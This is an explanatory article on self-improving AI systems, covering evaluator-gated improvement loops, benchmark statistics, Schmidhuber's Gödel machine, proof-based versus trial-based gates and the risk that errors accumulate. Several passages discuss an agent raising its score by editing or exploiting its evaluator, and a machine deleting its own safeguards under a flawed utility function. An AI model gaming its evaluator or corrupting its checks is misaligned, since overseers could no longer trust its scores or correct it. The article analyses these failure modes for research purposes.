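# Self-improving AI without proof: improvement by search, selection and benchmarking

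## What a self-improvement loop is and why its evaluator matters

A self-improving AI system is a program that helps to produce a better version of itself. The idea dates from the early decades of AI research, but working examples are recent. Many are coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, writing and running software, so they can work on their own code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026. It defines a self-improving system as one that takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". Without a way to score versions, nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement.

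Most such systems have four parts. The incumbent is the version now in use. A proposer generates a changed version of it, called the candidate. An evaluator scores the candidate, for instance by running it on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking), having it play a game, or having another model judge its work. A gate is a rule that determines from the scores whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The version that is kept becomes the starting point for the next round, and this cycle is called a self-improvement loop. The loop is recursive if the improved system also acts as the proposer in later rounds.

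### One round of a coding agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, one of the simplest of these loops. At first the agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, which was slow and used a lot of text. Each round begins with the evaluator, which tests the agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports from open-source projects, where automated tests decide whether a fix works), 50 competition-style programming problems, and two custom exercises, one in editing a file to match a target and one in finding where a codebase defines a given name. The results go into an archive of all versions of the agent so far.

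The best version in the archive then becomes the proposer. It looks through the archive, picks something to improve, and writes the change into its own code. Early rounds produced editing tools that alter selected lines instead of whole files, and the ninth produced a tool that finds definitions by parsing the code's syntax. The edited agent then attempts the same benchmarks. If it scores highest, it does the editing in the next round. Otherwise the earlier best version does. Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000, and the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 17% to a peak of 53%.

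Robeyns and his co-authors ranked versions by cost and speed as well as by how many tasks they solved. They gave the benchmark score a weight of 0.5, and low cost and short running time a weight of 0.25 each, measured against caps of $10 and 300 seconds per problem. Below those caps, saving either one dollar or thirty seconds per problem counted for as much as solving five percentage points more of the tasks. These weights are reasonable, but different ones could have led to a different version running the next round.

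### Three senses of improvement

People use "self-improvement" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for the others.

A loop can improve a product. AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent for discovering algorithms, found faster routines for multiplying matrices, among other things. The routines got better, while the program that searched for them stayed as it was. (The separation is not perfectly clean, since faster routines can speed up the training of the model inside AlphaEvolve.)

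A loop can also improve the system that runs in it, as SICA's does. Robeyns and colleagues don't count an earlier system, Automated Design of Agentic Systems, as self-improving, because its "meta-agent" edits a separate "target agent" and stays the same itself.

Finally, a system can become better at improving itself, so that it makes better changes than its ancestor would have made. Getting better at tasks does not guarantee this. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent benchmarked on poetry could write better poems without getting any better at modifying its own code. For coding agents the two skills overlap, because modifying oneself is a coding task. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that keeps a growing archive of its own variants, relies on that overlap, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) states it as a key assumption.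 *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) arranges existing systems along much the same progression. Its test of recursive self-improvement is whether a retained change alters how the system produces the next one, which a rising benchmark score cannot establish by itself.

### What the loop may edit and what stays fixed

No existing loop can edit everything. SICA changed only its harness, the code around the language model that controls its tools, memory and workflow. The hyperagents of Zhang and colleagues can edit an unusually wide range of components: prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and the procedure that proposes further changes. They cannot edit the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule that picks which version to modify next.

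The evaluator is kept fixed because an agent that could change it could most easily raise its score by making the evaluation easier. But a fixed evaluator also limits the loop, since changes aren't selected for benefits it doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues argue that the loop's ceiling depends on how well the automatic signal substitutes for human judgment. In their survey, the strongest results come from loops with the most reliable evaluators. Proof checkers rank highest, followed by running code against tests, then models acting as judges, and last a model's own confidence. Chen and colleagues describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

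One recent result seems to weaken the case for the evaluator's importance. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a loop that never runs its candidates on benchmark tasks while it is changing them. ELITE raised its agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two loops that do score their candidates reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as ELITE. So a loop can apparently do without benchmarking every candidate, at least in this setting. It is less clear that the benchmark itself can be dropped, because Ren and colleagues needed SWE-bench Pro to find out that the changes had helped. Without that measurement, a loop has no such check for when its changes start to make the agent worse.

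### How large an improvement can a benchmark detect?

Suppose an agent solves 30 of 60 tasks. (Sixty is realistic: on SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine ran more than that only for candidates that already looked strong.) How close is 50% to the agent's true success rate? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from all the tasks that the benchmark's makers might have included. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap between the measured score and the true rate, is then

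$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.065$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ the number of tasks. That is 6.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 37% to 63%.

A gate compares two uncertain scores, which is harder than estimating one. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, or about 9.1 points. A real gain of 3 points is a third of that, so a single run can't reliably detect it. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would also score 3 or more points higher by luck more than a third of the time. A gate that accepted any such lead would often make a false acceptance, adopting a change that does nothing. For a 3-point lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, each agent would have to attempt around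 2,100 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

Two methods can make the comparison more precise without a huge benchmark. The first is to give both agents the same tasks, so that the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set partly cancels. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 9.1 points to 6.5. The second is to have the agents attempt each task several times. This reduces the noise from chance in an agent's own runs, but not the noise from which tasks are in the benchmark. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, run-to-run chance accounts for two thirds of the variance. With that proportion, four attempts at each of the 60 tasks would cut the standard error of a single score from 6.5 points to 4.6, and no number of attempts would get it below 3.7.

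Measurements suggest that this worry applies to real agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, testing each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst scores of an identical agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at a sampling temperature of zero, which in theory removes randomness from the model's choice of words. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers four other tasks, about 54% of the variance in scores came from run-to-run noise rather than the agent's configuration. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, includes a re-analysis of a public model ranking. A third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. A gate typically makes the same sort of comparison, between two systems that are nearly alike.

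In rounds 12, 13 and 14, the SICA agent solved 44%, then 27%, then 53% of its 50 SWE-bench tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 7 points, and most of the changes from one round to the next during the run are small enough to be noise. Noise is a poor explanation for the overall rise of 36 points, which is about four standard errors of the difference, even though 53% is the highest of sixteen scores and so probably a little too high. The loop worked, but its scores are only weak evidence of which changes helped.

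### Noise and bias

Noise is the more tractable problem because it averages out. Four times as many tasks halve the standard error, so with enough computing power a designer can make it as small as needed. Bias is an error that points the same way every time. If an evaluator overstates the value of some kind of change by an amount $b$, and its noise has variance $\sigma^2$ per task, the expected squared error of a score from $n$ tasks is

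$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

and a larger $n$ shrinks only the second term.

Bias can enter an evaluation without anyone intending it, as the definition-finding tool from SICA's ninth round illustrates. SICA's inventors remark that the tool may have exploited the fact that their benchmarks were mostly in Python. If so, its score overstates how much it would help a programmer who works in other languages, and testing it on ten thousand more Python tasks would not correct the error. Bias can be harder to spot when a model judges its own work. Chen and colleagues point out that a generator and an evaluator with the same weights tend to have the same blind spots, so the loop rewards the mistakes the model is most confident about.

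The two errors also do different damage over many rounds. A noisy gate wastes effort and lets in useless or harmful changes roughly at random. A biased gate selects for changes that exploit the bias, and a more capable proposer will find more of them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

### Good's intelligence explosion

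Self-improvement matters beyond coding benchmarks because of an argument I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than humans can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) spells out the steps. A machine more intelligent than humans can design one more intelligent than any that humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

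Good's argument requires each machine to produce a better successor. A designer that works by trial also has to recognize the better successor among the candidates. If it cannot, it accepts useful and harmful changes in roughly the proportions in which the proposer makes them, and in a system that already works well, many changes will probably be harmful. The feedback may then stall, however inventive the proposer is. Smaller gains are also harder to evaluate, because detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks. Good's argument could still hold if gains stay large or if improved systems also build better evaluators. So far, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but it does not find that the process reliably accelerates.

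Researchers hold three views on how a system should decide to change itself. The first is that it should make a change only after proving that the change is beneficial, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine does. The second is that realistic systems can't produce such proofs and don't need them, because they can make progress by trying many changes and keeping those that score well. The third is that trial and selection work only as far as the evaluator can be trusted, so noise and bias in a system's assessment of itself limit how much it can improve.

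## The case for requiring proof before every change

The strictest gate proposed for a self-improvement loop is a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 that a formal system can contain statements about itself. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design, and working systems use weaker gates, but it shows what a gate would have to establish before anyone could rely on it completely.

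### How the Gödel machine works

The machine has one life of $T$ time steps, during which it receives inputs, produces outputs and collects rewards. Its designer gives it a utility function, which can be anything that a formula can express. Schmidhuber's main example is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

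Here $s$ is the complete state of the machine, including its program and memory, $Env$ is the state of the environment, and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$. The symbol $E_\mu$ is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by $\mu$, the probabilities of the environment's responses. The machine does not have to be given $\mu$, only a set of possibilities that includes it. The formula accounts for the time spent computing, because each step spent searching for proofs uses up one of the machine's limited number of steps.

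The initial software has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, which deals with the environment and may be mediocre. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a better program and so acts as both the proposer and the gate. It starts from axioms, statements that it accepts without proof, which cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's state;
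- the rewards for particular inputs and the costs of particular actions;
- whatever the designer knows or assumes about the environment;
- arithmetic and the rules of probability;
- the machine's initial state, including its own program;
- the utility function.

A program can contain a complete description of itself for the same reason that a program can print its own source code.

Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a long proof, while going through all possible proofs in order of length would take exponentially long. Shorter programs get more time: if the programming language has $K$ instructions, a program of $l$ instructions gets a share of about $K^{-l}$. With 16 instructions in the language, a ten-instruction program gets about a trillionth of the time, so the search takes on the order of a trillion times as long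 as running that program alone. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal in a sense common in computer science, because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the task. For a program of 100 instructions, though, the factor is around $10^{120}$. The machine might eventually replace its searcher with a faster one, but it must first use the slow searcher to find a proof that justifies the change. The paper leaves open which ready-made theorems a designer should supply to give a practical machine a reasonable start.

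The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording something it has observed in its own memory, so it cannot write down an invalid step. Alongside the proof it writes a candidate program, called *switchprog*. The search succeeds when the last line of the proof is a "target theorem" of this form:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

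The *switchbit* is a bit in memory, and $\oplus$ means "the same state, except that this bit has the value shown". If the bit is 1 at time $t_1$, the machine switches to *switchprog*. If it is 0, the current program continues. The theorem states that switching at $t_1$ has a higher expected utility than not switching. The theorem specifies a time because checking and switching take time, and a change that would help now might not help later. Once the machine has proved the theorem, it confirms that $t_1$ has not yet passed, sets the bit, waits for $t_1$, and runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher and even the axioms.

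### What the comparison guarantees

Suppose that the present program would collect 100 units of reward if nothing ever changed. The searcher finds a rewrite, A, that would collect 110 but would delete the searcher. If the search went on for another hour, it would find B, which is worth 150. A greedy gate compares 110 with 100 and accepts A. The Gödel machine compares A with leaving the program as it is, and the program as it is includes a searcher that is about to find B. Leaving it alone is therefore worth nearly 150. The target theorem for A is false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. (Had A kept the searcher, its value would have included the prospect of finding B later, and switching at once might have been right.)

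Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that whenever a Gödel machine rewrites itself, executing the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the target theorem, which the machine must prove before any rewrite, already includes this comparison.

"Globally optimal" here means only that the rewrite is better than whatever this searcher would have found, given its axioms and remaining time. A far better program might exist that the searcher could never prove to be better. The comparison also makes target theorems harder to prove, because a proof has to rule out that waiting would be better. This is easy for some changes. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher with negligible overhead. The searcher will now find sooner whatever it would have found anyway,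 so the machine can prove that rewriting has higher utility than waiting without calculating either utility. It would be much harder to justify a rewrite that gives something up, as A did.

If the axioms are true, the machine has three guarantees:

1. Every change raises expected utility. A change can still turn out badly through bad luck, but it is a good bet on the machine's assumptions.
2. The comparison covers the machine's whole remaining life, including later rewrites. A change that improves performance today but makes the machine worse at improving itself has to be worth that loss.
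3. The present utility function judges every change, including changes to the utility function. The machine cannot adopt a new function that merely promises larger rewards, unless the old one also rates the switch as an improvement.

A benchmark gate guarantees much less than a proof does. Passing SICA's gate showed only that a version had the best score so far on a particular set of tasks.

The third guarantee protects the utility function as written, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the machine maximizes reward by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. There, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, based on a valid proof that the deletion is an improvement under the utility function.

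### Small risks over many changes

Another argument for proof concerns reliability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the safety of advanced AI, worried less about missed gains than about a system damaging its own goals while rewriting itself. Around 2006 he compared the problem to chip design. Nobody can patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it leaves the factory, so engineers use machine-checked proofs to make sure it works. Such a proof is as reliable at ten billion steps as at ten. Yudkowsky later developed the idea with Marcello Herreshoff. They wanted an agent to be able to modify itself a billion times without a significant independent chance of disaster each time.

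If each change has a chance $\varepsilon$ of causing a ruinous error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such error in $n$ changes is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each change carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin over 1,000 changes is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$. Over 15 rounds, the length of SICA's run, the chance is 1.5%. Over 10,000 changes, ruin is almost certain.

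To keep the total risk over a billion changes below 1%, each change must carry a risk below about 1 in 100 billion. Testing can hardly establish a risk that low. If a candidate passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% interval). Each change would therefore need about 300 billion trials without a failure, under conditions that match those the system will later meet.

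Requiring proof keeps risk from accumulating with each change because the errors would share a common cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong or the proof checker has a flaw. Many changes may go wrong in that case, but otherwise none of them causes the kind of error that the proofs exclude. The total risk of such an error is therefore at most about 1%, whether the system changes itself ten times or a billion times. This bound holds only while the system relies on the same axioms and they remain true. If the system adds a new assumption with every change, the risk accumulates again.

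How much weight this argument deserves depends mostly on which errors count as ruinous. Many errors in a coding agent are easy to undo, since a loop like SICA's can go back to an earlier version. The calculation applies to errors that nobody notices, or that disable the means of correcting them, such as a corrupted goal or a broken evaluator. These may be rare in a short benchmark run, but they matter much more for a system that acts in the world and keeps changing itself for years.

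The risk per change can also fall over time. If the first change has a 1% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% no matter how many changes follow. But the risk does not fall by itself, and halving it each time soon requires the same extreme confidence that testing cannot supply. A designer can also set a total error budget and divide it among statistical tests, as *SGM* (2025) does with its Statistical Gödel Machine.

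Proof runs into a logical problem when the new version also acts on proofs. According to Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an agent cannot formally trust its own reasoning, so it is hard to see how it could trust a successor that reasons in the same way.

### True axioms and useful axioms

Schmidhuber (2006) gave a general reason for preferring theorems to heuristics, which are methods that work without a proof that they must. A better heuristic soon replaces an old one, while a theorem lasts. But a theorem only establishes what follows from its axioms. The global optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not contradict each other. Consistency is not enough to make the rewrites good, because consistent axioms can describe a computer with more memory than the real one has.

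This problem seems manageable for the hardware and the initial program, because engineers know how a processor should behave and can write it down. But physical hardware makes errors, and Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine would have to treat its theorems as true only with some probability.

The environment is much harder to describe in axioms. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot whose goal is to avoid hunger. It is 8:00 pm, the fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The robot has no time to plan the best route, but it should be able to prove that setting out now is better than following its present policy. This would be obvious to a person, but a formal proof would need axioms about opening hours, streets, food and the robot's legs, and about how likely each of them is to fail. If the shop has closed early for a holiday, the robot will not get food even though its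 proof is valid.

The designer could make weaker assumptions. Schmidhuber allows axioms that state only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, which is very likely to be true. However, a proof must then either hold for every environment the axioms allow or weight those environments by assumed probabilities. Almost every change of behaviour makes results worse in some computable environment. Weak axioms therefore prove little about how to act, and axioms strong enough to prove more are also more likely to be false. Making the searcher faster avoids much of this difficulty, which may be why it is a convenient example.

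Schmidhuber acknowledges the other main limitation, that the machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements have no proof in a given system, and others have proofs too long to find in the time available. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also proves that improvement is undecidable in general, so no procedure could recognize every good change. Schmidhuber argues that humans cannot do much either when a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness.

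This reply is not very convincing. Humans adopt unproved changes all the time, and many of them work. Nobody proved that any of SICA's edits would help, yet the agent became much better over its run. A designer has to weigh the safety of waiting for proofs against the improvements lost in the meantime. For a coding agent on a benchmark, the safety clearly isn't worth the loss. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that working systems have indeed replaced the Gödel machine's guarantee with statistical approximations. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the Gödel machine's inventor, presents one of these systems, a coding agent, as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine.

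### Does better theorem proving help?

In 2003 the most obvious objection to the Gödel machine was that computers were bad at proving theorems. Schmidhuber could only reply that important results, such as the four colour theorem, already depended heavily on automated proof search. That objection is much weaker now. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and wrote some of the proofs in a form that software can check. If proof search was the main obstacle, the Gödel machine should now be much closer to practical.

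Mathematicians agree on the exact statement of a famous conjecture long before anyone can prove it, but a change to a coding agent comes with no such statement. It is unclear, for example, what theorem one would try to prove about SICA's tool for editing selected lines of a file. A formal description is possible in principle, because whoever holds the agent's code and the weights of its language model knows them exactly. If the list of tasks and all randomness are fixed, one can even prove that the new version scores higher by running both versions and recording the results. The Gödel machine has an instruction for this, which turns the observed contents of memory into a theorem. Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

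In this sense a benchmark run is already a proof, though only about the benchmark. The designer wants to know about future tasks, and a theorem about those needs an axiom connecting them to the old ones, such as that both are random samples from the same source. A proof that the change probably helps would then be ordinary statistics in formal notation. If testing on 50 tasks leaves a standard error of 7 points, a better theorem prover will not reduce it. Better proof search makes it easier to derive what follows from the axioms and the data, but it does not supply more data or show that future tasks will resemble past ones.

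The same gap appears in a loop built to produce proofs. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan, 2026) describes an agent that had 24 hours to improve a workflow for writing proofs in Lean 4, a proof checker. The workflow generates a proof, submits it to the checker, and tries to repair it if it fails. The share of 48 held-out problems that the workflow could prove rose from 29.4% to 49.4% with a standard loop, and to 71.2% with one in which the agent investigates why failures recur before making further edits. On programs for Verus, a tool that checks code against written conditions, the corresponding figures were 14.8%, 33.4% and 59.2%.

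The checker examines every proof, so a wrong one cannot pass. It does not test whether an edit improves the workflow, and the loop accepts edits according to their results on development problems. In one example, the agent raised the number of lemmas (smaller results that a proof can use) shown to the language model to 20, which overflowed the model's context. It cut the number to 15, which left out lemmas that the proof needed, and then tried 18, which overflowed again. No available theorem determines how many lemmas a language model should see. When Jiang and colleagues audited five runs of the standard loop, 27 of the 79 edits with a measured effect had lowered the pass rate. Some of those drops may have been noise, but the workflow still needed testing even though every proof was checked.

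A capable model could also draft the missing axioms, which may be useful. But a checker can only confirm that a conclusion follows from a statement, not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, if a sorting program is only required to produce output in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, because the author forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. With sorting, people notice the omission and add the second condition, but nobody has a list of conditions known to be complete for "a better assistant" or "a safer successor".

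### Where proof already works as a gate

Proof works well where the old version can serve as the specification, most clearly in code optimization. A superoptimizer is a program that searches for a faster sequence of machine instructions to replace an existing one. It has to show only that the new sequence gives the same result as the old one for every input, so it doesn't need a description of what the code is for. Automatic solvers can often prove this equivalence for short pieces of code.

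Dividing a signed integer by two, for example, is slower on many processors than shifting its bits one place to the right. The two operations give the same result except for odd negative numbers. Division in most programming languages rounds toward zero, so −3 becomes −1, while the shift rounds down and gives −2. Replacing the division with a shift would pass a test suite that has no odd negative numbers. A solver that analyzes all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit inputs together finds the counterexample.

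The proof here shows only that behaviour stays the same. The optimizer usually measures the gain in speed or estimates it from a model of the processor. This resembles a relaxed version of the target theorem that Schmidhuber also describes, with $\geq$ in place of $>$. Under that version, the machine may change itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse.

A coding agent could use such a gate for parts of its harness. It could rewrite a slow search function, prove the new one equivalent, and adopt it if it runs faster. This would have counted as progress for SICA, whose ranking also rewarded speed. But the method can't give an agent new abilities, because a change that lets it solve more tasks necessarily changes its behaviour.

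For those changes, a designer can still use both proof and testing. The designer might prove that a candidate's code never writes to the evaluator's files or exceeds a spending limit, then run a benchmark to test whether the candidate is useful. These properties concern ordinary code with exact rules, so proving them doesn't require formalizing future tasks or predicting what a language model will write. Requiring such proofs would address part of Yudkowsky's concern about accumulating risk, but only for ruinous errors that someone has defined in advance.

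## The case for improving by trial and selection

Biological evolution produced the human brain without proof that any change would help. Mutations occurred at random, most of those that had any effect did harm, and variants that left more descendants became more common. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, uses this history to argue for an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) that would search for the components of intelligence, including the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and the environments it learns in. Most researchers instead invent such components one at a time, assuming that somebody will eventually fit them all together. Clune argues that his approach is the only one certain to be possible, because evolution has already produced intelligence this way.

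Science and medicine also make progress without proofs of benefit. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, and regulators approve drugs because patients who took them in trials did better than those who did not. In machine learning, a method may stay in use even after its proof is found to be wrong. Adam, an update rule used to train many neural networks, came with a proof that it converges on a class of simple problems. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and two colleagues found an error in the proof and a simple problem on which Adam fails. People continued to use Adam because it still worked on the networks they cared about.

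Clune also sees a trend in the field's history from hand-designed systems to learned ones. Researchers first wrote computer vision programs by hand. Later they hand-designed only the features, such as detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012, networks learned the whole task from data and did better. Clune expects the design of learning systems to go the same way, but he is very unsure whether automated search will reach general AI before human engineers do.

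Selection works if the evaluator is reliable. Suppose 1 in 100 proposed changes helps, and the evaluator accepts that one and rejects the other 99. The system then improves about once every 100 attempts, even though its proposer is nearly always wrong. A better proposer would speed this up but isn't necessary. Nobody has to explain why a change helps, so the system can use improvements that the Gödel machine would have to ignore for lack of a proof.

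Evolution shows that improvement by trial and selection can work, but Clune describes the computation it needed as unfathomable. Evolution also had an unusually good evaluator, since success in evolution means leaving descendants, whereas a benchmark score is only a proxy for what a designer wants. Evolution could continue despite constant failures because a harmful mutation usually killed one organism without harming the rest of the population. A system that modifies its only copy needs some other way to recover from mistakes.

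### Undoing changes that don't pay off

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) described a gate of this kind in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, six years before Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine. Their learning system can change its own behaviour freely, but it saves the old settings each time. At occasional checkpoints, the success-story algorithm compares the average reward per time step since the most recent surviving change with the average since the surviving change before it. If the first average is no higher than the second, the algorithm undoes the most recent change and repeats the test on the one before.

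Suppose a system earns 100 units of reward in its first 1,000 steps and then makes change A. By step 2,000 its total is 250. It has earned 0.15 units per step since A, compared with 0.125 overall, so the algorithm keeps A. The system then makes change B, and by step 3,000 its total is 370. It has earned 0.12 per step since B, which is less than the 0.135 since A, so the algorithm removes B. It then tests A again and keeps it, because 0.135 is above the overall average of 0.123.

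If $R(t)$ is the total reward up to time $t$, and the surviving changes began at times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_k$, every checkpoint leaves the system with a history in which

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}$$

The reward measured after a change includes any reward from later changes, so an early change gets credit for making later ones possible. The Gödel machine also takes later changes into account, but it has to prove their effects in advance. The success-story algorithm instead measures reward after changes are made, and assumes that those that have helped so far will keep helping.

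Schmidhuber and his co-authors tested the method in a maze with seven goals, where the learner searched for short programs that steered an agent to each goal in turn. After each success, it made the instructions in the successful program more likely in future. When all seven goals first appeared together, this cut the number of steps needed to find them from 27.8 million to 289,000. Adding the success-story algorithm reduced it to 230,000. Over the whole series of tasks, undoing changes cut the total from 1.82 million steps to 873,000, and only about 6% of the changes survived. The learner on its own also needed a carefully chosen learning rate, while the combined system solved every task at every rate the researchers tried. In one case, the learner favored the shortest solution for the fifth goal too strongly. As time passed without reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes behind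 this, and the learner found the sixth goal sooner.

The method's weakness is that it compares different periods of one system's life, with no control group to show how much reward the system would have received without the change. If the tasks happen to get easier, useless changes look good, and if they get harder, the algorithm may discard useful ones. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee steadily rising reward or predict how fast a system will improve.

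A later proposal made the changes smaller and rated them continuously. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) object in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* that research on self-improvement usually takes a candidate change as given and asks whether the agent can prove it beneficial. They think it matters more where candidates come from and how an agent becomes able to judge them. Their experience-based AI stores knowledge in many small pieces called granules, which serve as models for predicting events and choosing actions. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017) requires each self-modification to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The system adds a granule, rates its performance, and deletes it if it does badly. Steunebrink calls the resulting record a backward-looking "proof" of improvement.

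Bas Steunebrink prefers experience to proof partly because axioms about the environment are hard to write, according to the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work. The 2016 paper adds that a system with perfect proofs would optimize a flawed utility function perfectly. This is a fair point, but a system that rates its changes by experience also needs a standard of success, which can be flawed too. Steunebrink's argument in *About Understanding and Values* that such a system improves itself also assumes a world that has regularities to exploit and is "not too deceptive and adversarial". The approach has at least one implementation, AERA, but the case for it rests more on its design than on measured gains.

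### The local guarantee of gradient descent

Neural networks mostly improve by gradient descent. The loss measures how badly a network does on its training data, and its gradient shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each of the network's weights. Gradient descent moves the weights a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A theorem guarantees that a small enough step lowers the loss whenever the gradient isn't zero. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber describes gradient descent as a way to "differentiate our wishes with respect to programs".

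The descent lemma states when a step must help. Let $f$ be the loss, $w$ the weights and $\eta$ the step size, so that the new weights are $w - \eta\nabla f(w)$. Suppose the gradient cannot change too abruptly: between any two points, it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Then

$$f(w - \eta\nabla f(w)) \;\le\; f(w) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla f(w)\|^2$$

If the gradient is not zero and the step size $\eta$ is between 0 and $2/L$, the loss must fall. For example, the loss $f(w) = 2w^2$ has $L = 4$, so any positive step size below 0.5 reduces the loss unless $w$ is already 0. Starting from $w = 3$, a step size of 0.1 moves $w$ to 1.8 and cuts the loss from 18 to about 6.5. A step size of 0.6 overshoots to $w = -4.2$ and raises the loss to about 35.

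This is a real proof of improvement, and it is easy because it covers only one step and the training loss. It doesn't show that the network will do better on new data or that the process will end at the best solution. Its conditions also fail in practice. Developers usually don't know $L$ for a large network, and some common networks have sharp corners where no such $L$ exists. Developers also estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples. If the estimate is right on average and its variance is $\sigma^2$, the bound holds only for the average outcome and gains an extra term, $L\eta^2\sigma^2/2$, on the right. Near a minimum the gradient is small, so this noise term can outweigh the expected gain. Developers therefore choose step sizes by trial and monitor the loss on held-out data. Training works even though they don't prove that each update helped.

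### Architecture search and random search

Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. Many design decisions, such as how many layers a network should have or how they should connect, do not change the loss smoothly. Evolutionary architecture search instead trains a population of networks, scores each on validation data, keeps the better ones and makes small random changes to them. In 2019 Clune reported that networks found by architecture search held the records on CIFAR and ImageNet, two heavily studied image benchmarks.

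A search that tries thousands of designs may find a good one without learning anything along the way, so a record result doesn't show how much selection contributed. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested this in 2019 by picking architectures at random from the same space of designs, training them and keeping the best. With early stopping for poor candidates, random search did at least as well as ENAS, a leading architecture search method, on both an image and a text benchmark. A version in which the candidates shared weights achieved the best result of any architecture search on the text benchmark.

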